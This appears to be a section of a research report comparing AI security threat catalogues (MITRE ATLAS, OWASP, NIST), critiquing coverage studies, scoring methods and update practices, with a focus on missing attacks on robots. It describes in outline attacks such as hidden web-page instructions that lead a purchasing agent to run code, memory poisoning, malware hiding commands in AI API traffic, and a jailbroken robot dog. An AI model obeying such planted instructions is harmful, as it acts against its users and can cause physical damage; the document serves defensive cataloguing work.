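Foundjem and colleagues report several threats that ATLAS does not cover. These include the theft of commercial language models through repeated queries, the leakage of memorised training data, and a newer method in which an attacker uses a model's own comparisons between possible inputs to find one that works. The claims about theft and leakage are hard to accept as they stand, because six months earlier Kiribuchi and colleagues had matched model extraction to the ATLAS entry Extract ML Model and data extraction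 to the entry LLM Data Leakage.

The two teams may have expected different levels of detail. ATLAS has an entry for extracting a model, but perhaps not for the exact method used in a recent paper against a particular company's service. If every new variant counts as a gap, no catalogue can close them all. The third claim is more convincing as a gap in detail, but a jailbreak found this way would still fit the general entry for jailbreaks.

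The paper also used an old copy of ATLAS, which had 14 tactics, 52 techniques and 39 sub-techniques, with case studies up to 2024. ATLAS was already larger when the paper appeared and now has nearly twice as many techniques, so the list of missing threats needs checking again before anyone relies on it.

One of the study's tables gives "ATLAS IDs" such as IMP-T1565 and EXF-T1040, but real ATLAS identifiers begin with "AML", so readers can't look these entries up to check whether the matches are fair. The numbers resemble those in ATT&CK, where T1565 is data manipulation and T1040 is listening in on network traffic, but the table uses them for reward-model hacking and for leaks during fine-tuning.

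Two cybersecurity professionals checked the labels that recorded when in a model's life each flaw appears and which layer of software it affects. Their agreement was very high, but that doesn't show they would have agreed about what ATLAS lacks.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues wrote their study for Crew Scaler, a small American organisation, in response to a request for information from NIST. They compiled an 86-chapter description of modern agent systems, then used a generative AI model to analyse each component from an attacker's perspective. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats. One professional with an agent certification from NVIDIA did the first review. The final list has 193 main items in nine categories, including memory poisoning, data leakage and tool misuse.

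The way the list was made puts NIST at a disadvantage compared with the other frameworks. The prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from those NIST had already documented, and the researchers named the 2025 taxonomy as one of the documents to avoid repeating. This was a sensible way to find new threats to agents, but it excluded most of the threats that the NIST taxonomy covers well. NIST was almost certain to score low on the rest, so a low score doesn't show that the taxonomy is poor.

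Some items also overlap. One concerns users who can't see which tools an agent has run, and its examples include inline suggestions in a document and messages in a chat window. Two later items cover the same problem, one for inline suggestions and one for chat windows. A framework that omits hidden tool use could therefore lose marks for it three times.

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, but Nguyen and colleagues also write that no framework covers a majority of any single category. The two statements can't both be true if "coverage" means the same thing in each, because an average above 65% requires at least one category to be above 50%.

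The likely explanation is the scale. Each framework got one of three scores on each item, and the published averages suggest that the scores ran from 1 to 3, with 1 for no coverage. If the percentage is the average score *s* divided by the maximum, OWASP's average would be:

*s* = 0.653 × 3 = 1.96

On that scale, a framework that covered nothing would still get 1 out of 3, or 33%. Starting the scale from zero gives a more natural figure:

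(*s* − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.96 / 2 = 48%

OWASP would then fall just short of half, which fits the second statement. The correction changes low scores more. The lowest-scoring category was non-determinism, meaning that an agent may behave differently each time it gets the same task. Its average across all 16 frameworks was 1.231, which is 41% by the first calculation and 12% by the second.

The ranking may still be useful to a company that runs teams of software agents, since changing the scale doesn't change the order of the frameworks. It is much less useful to a robot maker, because none of the nine categories is about physical effects and many of the listed threats to tool use concern approval screens. In one, an attacker submits a risky request on a Friday, and the system approves it automatically after two hours because the reviewers have gone home.

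### An outdated claim about ATLAS

A March 2026 draft from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, incorrectly states that ATLAS excludes lateral movement and command and control. Both are ATLAS tactics. MITRE's data file lists their creation dates as 11 April 2024 for Command and Control and 27 October 2025 for Lateral Movement.

The copy that Foundjem and colleagues analysed had 14 tactics, and the current file has 16. The two extra tactics have the newest creation dates in the file. A tactic can be released after its creation date, but even the later of these two dates is more than four months before the draft, so Foundjem and colleagues may have used an old copy.

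The mistake in the draft could lead the owner of a robot fleet to conclude that ATLAS has nothing on lateral movement, which includes infections that spread between robots, as researchers feared with the Unitree flaw. ATLAS does have a lateral movement tactic, but it is of limited help here. MITRE's description covers intruders who move towards stores of models, databases, training systems and AI agents, and it doesn't mention one machine infecting another by radio. Anyone who repeats a claim that a catalogue lacks something should first open the current file and read the entry as well as its title.

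### Scores for attacks on robots

None of these four studies scores the catalogues on their coverage of attacks against robots. Foundjem and colleagues come closest, with a list of incidents that includes two cases about Tesla's Autopilot and one about a military drone in Libya.

In one of the Tesla cases, three small stickers at an intersection could make the car swerve into the wrong lane. The study records this as an attack on confidentiality and integrity, and lists its tactics as preparing the attack and causing an impact. It leaves the columns for initial access and access to the model blank, although putting stickers on a road is the kind of physical access that ATLAS describes. It lists "human life" as the goal only in the drone case. A count based on these records would miss how the attacker reached the car and the danger to its passengers.

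Testing the catalogues against the 38 threats in Nagaraja and colleagues' appendix would overstate how much the catalogues cover. The researchers found those threats using the same catalogues, along with surveys of robot security, so most of the 38 began as catalogue entries and would match them.

The 18-cell test took its attacks from published experiments instead, but nobody has checked its grades independently. A second grader could help, but the usual percentage of agreement would be misleading because so many cells have the same grade. Cohen's kappa, the measure Foundjem and colleagues used for their labels, corrects for this:

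κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of cells on which two graders agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the graders agree no more often than they would by chance.

Suppose a second person graded ATLAS and reached the same totals (two named, 15 general and one absent) but disagreed with the first about two of the 18 cells. They would agree on 89% of the cells, but they would agree on about 71% if both assigned those totals at random. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.62, well below the 0.93 that Foundjem and colleagues report for their labels. With so few cells, each disagreement has a large effect, so a serious comparison of the catalogues would need many more attacks on robots as well as a second person to grade them.

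## How the catalogues are updated

MITRE, OWASP and NIST would take very different amounts of time to add a newly published attack on a robot. MITRE moved ATLAS to monthly releases in 2026. OWASP's last two lists for language models came out about 20 months apart. NIST published the first two editions of its taxonomy 14 months apart and had not published a third 20 months after the second.

Robots fit within the scope of all three catalogues, so the shortage of entries about them probably has more to do with who proposes entries and what those people work on.

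### Submissions and monthly releases at MITRE

People outside MITRE can propose a technique, a defence or a case study for ATLAS. A demonstration in a research setting is enough evidence for the lowest maturity level. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project called Secure AI made submitting easier and introduced the monthly releases. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started the project in 2024 so that its member companies could help extend the catalogue. By May 2026 they had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

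| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 |
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 |
| Between November 2025 and February 2026 | 84 | 56 |
| July 2026 | 101 | 77 |

The June 2021 figures come from MITRE's (2021) release note for the launch of the ATLAS website. MITRE's October note (2021) gives the same totals but two more case studies. The fourth row is less certain. Vectra AI dates the total of 84 techniques to November 2025, but *MITRE Corporation*, a profile on an unofficial website, dates it to February 2026. One of these dates is probably wrong, because the profile also reports that the January release added at least 18 techniques.

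ATLAS gained 36 techniques in the 51 months to September 2025 and 35 in the next ten months, about five times the earlier monthly rate.

MITRE seems to have dropped some tactics from ATLAS and restored them later, even though the total was 16 in both June 2021 and July 2026. MITRE imported 14 of the original 16 from ATT&CK, but its data file gives creation dates between October 2023 and October 2025 for four tactics that ATT&CK already had, including Lateral Movement.

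Users also need a quick way to see what has changed in each monthly release, but the dates in the file don't provide one. The first seven technique entries all have the same modification date, 27 May 2026, which suggests that MITRE edited many entries at once. To find out whether an entry's meaning had changed, an engineer would have to compare the old text with the new.

### Agent techniques from Zenity

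Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, supplied much of ATLAS's material on them. In September 2025, MITRE worked with Zenity on new entries about poisoning an agent's memory, changing its settings and using its tools to send out stolen data. Zenity lists five more techniques that it helped to shape in early 2026:

- AI Service API (AML.T0096)
- AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098)
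- AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099)
- AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100)
- Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101)

One piece of malware, SesameOp, inspired the more general technique AI Service API. SesameOp gave an intruder hidden access to a computer and received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building agents, so its traffic looked like ordinary use of AI. Zenity contributed a case study of it (AML.CS0042), based on public research.

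The clickbait entry covers web pages that lure an agent into clicking a link or copying malicious code. Zenity gives a hypothetical example in which a purchasing agent finds hidden instructions on a supplier's page, downloads a file and runs an internal tool on it. MITRE may have had better evidence for the entry. The attack closely resembles one in which a robot reads and obeys a printed instruction, but ATLAS has no separate entry for that.

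Zenity has a commercial reason to contribute. It says buyers increasingly check whether a security product maps its alerts to ATLAS, and a company that helps write the entries is well placed to pass that check. This incentive doesn't make the entries wrong, but ATLAS may grow fastest where companies already have products to sell.

### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE has also begun to publish rapid response reports, because a month can be a long time to wait when attackers are already using a new method. In February 2026, it investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight.

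*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) briefly describes the method. The team matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the order of the steps, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on.

Suppose one attacker reaches an agent through a web page, another through a malicious add-on and a third through an exposed control panel, but all three then change the agent's settings. The settings are a chokepoint, so a defender who protects them stops all three attacks without blocking every way in. A warehouse cart's controller is a similar point because every order from the planner passes through it, but ATLAS has no technique that an analyst could use to mark it.

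The *MITRE Corporation* profile attributes seven new techniques and one case study (AML.CS0050) to the investigation. The profile's total for that month is doubtful, so the count of seven may also be inexact.

### OWASP's vote and incident data

Until 2026, OWASP ranked the risks in its list for language models by practitioner vote. For the 2026 edition, it also used incident records. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project leaders collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. They built classifiers to sort the records by risk, and 6,639 of the records (86%) contained enough detail to be sorted.

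The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. ReversingLabs attributes these weights to the project leaders, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes the OWASP document at length, gives the same figures. OWASP's press release confirms only that the project tested its experts' judgement against thousands of incidents. The leaders gave the vote more weight because they didn't want one unusual year of incidents to overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

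If each risk gets a vote score *v* and an incident score *e*, both out of 100, the simplest way to combine them is:

total = 0.75*v* + 0.25*e*

Take two invented risks. Risk A gets 80 from the voters and 20 from the incidents, and risk B gets 70 and 60.

| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 60 + 5 = 65 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 52.5 + 15 = 67.5 |

Voters preferred A, but B ranks higher overall. A risk that trails in the vote overtakes its rival only if its lead on incidents is more than three times its deficit in the vote. B's 40-point lead on incidents exceeds 30, which is three times its 10-point deficit in the vote. If voters had given B 65, it would have needed a lead of more than 45 points on incidents and would have ranked below A.

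OWASP probably didn't average the risks' positions in the two rankings. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, so its average position would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly in both. If it came second in each, its average would be 2, which would put it ahead of prompt injection, the risk OWASP lists first. A method based on scores can produce the published order if prompt injection won the vote by a wide enough margin.

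Misinformation had the widest gap in the other direction, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident records. It rose only from ninth place to seventh. Invicti calls even that "probably still conservative", because a wrong answer can now lead an agent to take a wrong action.

The quality of the incident score depends on the classifiers, and neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti gives their error rate. If the classifiers put 5% of the records in the wrong category, about 330 incidents would count towards the wrong risk. That would hardly affect a category with thousands of records, but it could move a small one several places in the ranking.

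The choice of sources is a bigger problem when a catalogue covers attacks on robots. Vulnerability databases record flaws in particular software products, so a collision caused by an altered sign may not appear in any of them.

### Dated editions at NIST

NIST's procedure is the slowest of the three. NIST (2019) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in October 2019 and took comments until January 2020. NIST (2023) replaced that draft with a new one in March 2023 and took comments until the end of September. The first edition appeared in January 2024, more than four years after the original draft.

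NIST can correct small mistakes between editions. On 1 April 2025, it replaced the PDF of the 2025 edition to update the affiliations of Vassilev and colleagues and improve the figures' alt text. In June, it acknowledged the error in the index but left the correction for a future version. That version hadn't appeared by November 2026, so the index had been faulty for more than a year, and readers who downloaded the document without checking its web page may not have known.

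A slow procedure has advantages for a reference work. A regulator can cite the 2025 edition and know that the text won't change next month, and critics have time to object before a definition becomes official. The delay is also less of a problem for NIST than it would be for MITRE, because NIST's general classes go out of date more slowly than ATLAS's specific techniques.

### The cost of changing a number

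An OWASP identifier is also a rank, so a risk gets a new number whenever it moves up or down the list. Only the top two risks kept their numbers between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Respan lists the numbers from all three editions.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM06 | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Unbounded consumption (model denial of service in 2023) | LLM04 | LLM10 | LLM06 |
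| Improper output handling | LLM02 | LLM05 | LLM10 |

LLM06 has therefore referred to a different risk in every edition. AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, a table that matches OWASP's risks to controls, uses LLM06 for excessive agency but doesn't say which year's list it follows. A reader who looked up LLM06 in the 2026 list would find unbounded consumption. A robot maker that used the wrong list might cap spending on its cart's cloud model and believe it had restricted what the cart could do.

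Adding the year to an entry's number solves most of this problem. OWASP headed its own page "LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency", which remains correct even if the ranking changes. Respan advises testers to record which edition their findings refer to.

When OWASP divides a category, knowing the year of the list isn't enough to place an old finding in the new categories. The 2023 list had an entry called Insecure Plugin Design, and OWASP later split its contents between excessive agency and supply chain. Suppose a tester reported in 2023 that a plugin let any user move a robot arm. To update the report, someone would have to reread it and decide whether the plugin had too much power or came from an untrustworthy source.

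OWASP also changed how it links its list to other catalogues. Invicti reports that a single appendix now maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK, and lists the version used for each. Recording the versions prevents a link's meaning from changing unnoticed, but the appendix will slowly go out of date because MITRE can publish a dozen new ATLAS releases before the next OWASP list.

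ATLAS avoids the ranking problem because it doesn't number techniques by importance. A new technique gets a new number, and existing techniques keep theirs. When MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation in September 2025, it updated the existing entry instead of replacing it. Because an entry's text can change while its number stays the same, a test report should give the release as well as the number. MITRE has made this easier by naming releases by year and month, such as 2026.07. It used to give them version numbers, such as 5.4.0.

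Names can vary even within one publisher's documents. OWASP used the name "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in the December 2025 press release announcing its list for agents, but "Agent Goal Hijack" in the list itself. Citing the identifier ASI01 with the year is safer than citing either name.

### Why agents entered before robots

OWASP had published a separate list for software agents by the end of 2025, and ATLAS had dozens of entries on them by the middle of 2026. Robots have neither, although Robey and colleagues jailbroke a commercially available robot dog in 2024.

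Few incidents involving robots have been reported, and the catalogues have more material on AI agents. The website Claw Times (2026) complained that OWASP's round-up of incidents for the first quarter of 2026 was already behind, because researchers had since disclosed flaws in several agent products, including ones from Microsoft and Salesforce. MITRE's rapid response reports also start from real events, so they are unlikely to cover a robot until someone publicly reports an attack on it.

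ATLAS accepts research demonstrations, so it could include attacks on robots even without incidents. OWASP's list could include them too, because incidents count for only a quarter of its ranking. Prompt injection came first with relatively few incidents, and a risk to robots could also rank high if it got enough votes.

The explanation that contributors come from enterprise software fits the evidence better. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for work on ATLAS. Five are banks, and most of the rest sell software, security or consulting. Their early scenarios for mock attacks included prompt injection against company chatbots. Zenity's examples are about web browsers and shared documents, and the four sponsors that OWASP welcomed in September 2026 all sell security products to companies. The six people who wrote NIST's 2025 edition came from NIST, a university, Cisco and two government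 AI institutes.

Siemens, which makes industrial equipment, is among the 16, so machine builders weren't completely absent. But the list doesn't show what each organisation contributed, and Siemens also has ordinary office networks to protect. The list also doesn't prove that the contributors' interests caused the gap. Banks may have joined because attackers were already targeting their agents, and few robot makers may have joined because there had been few incidents involving robots.

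A robot maker could have asked for changes to the catalogues, since NIST's 2023 draft was open for comment for nearly seven months and ATLAS takes submissions. Some specialists in robot security built their own resources instead, such as the Robot Vulnerability Database and its companion scoring system.

MITRE covers industrial equipment in a separate part of ATT&CK, and standards bodies have long written rules about moving machinery. This division of labour could explain why ATLAS has no technique for disabling a safety stop, but not why it lacks an entry for a printed note that misleads a robot's planner, because that attack works on the model itself.

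MITRE also hasn't kept a strict division between ATT&CK and ATLAS for agents. ATT&CK has long covered stealing passwords and destroying data, yet ATLAS has separate techniques for doing both through an agent's tools. By the same reasoning, an attack that makes a robot break a shelf through its planner seems to deserve its own entry.

### Plans and automated proposals

The next steps Cunningham and Dotter describe are for software rather than robots. MITRE planned to release code for mock attacks on AI systems and connect it to Caldera, its program for simulating intruders. It also planned an "ATLAS AI Agent" that would draw on a searchable map of the catalogue. OWASP's Physical AI initiative is much more relevant to robots but is still only a proposal.

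It isn't clear whether MITRE's agent will suggest new entries or only help people find existing ones. If it suggests entries, MITRE would need to measure how many of its suggestions were good and how many new attacks it missed. The study that used a generative model to list threats to groups of agents gives only a rough idea of the first number. The study's final list was about 11% as long as the model's, but the researchers may have merged many good candidates that overlapped, so this isn't an accuracy rate.

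Someone could propose a robot technique without waiting for such a tool. The invented entry below uses the fields in MITRE's data file and copies the form of AML.T0101, the entry on destroying data.

| Field | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Name | Physical Harm via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Tactic | Impact |
| Description | An attacker makes an agent use its movement tools to injure someone or damage property |
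| Platform | Agentic AI |
| Evidence | Robey and colleagues' jailbreak of the Unitree Go2 |
| Maturity | Feasible or Demonstrated |

The maturity level would be the hardest field to fill in. The Go2 physically carried out the attackers' orders, but the researchers staged the danger. MITRE would have to decide whether that counts as demonstrating physical harm or only unwanted movement.
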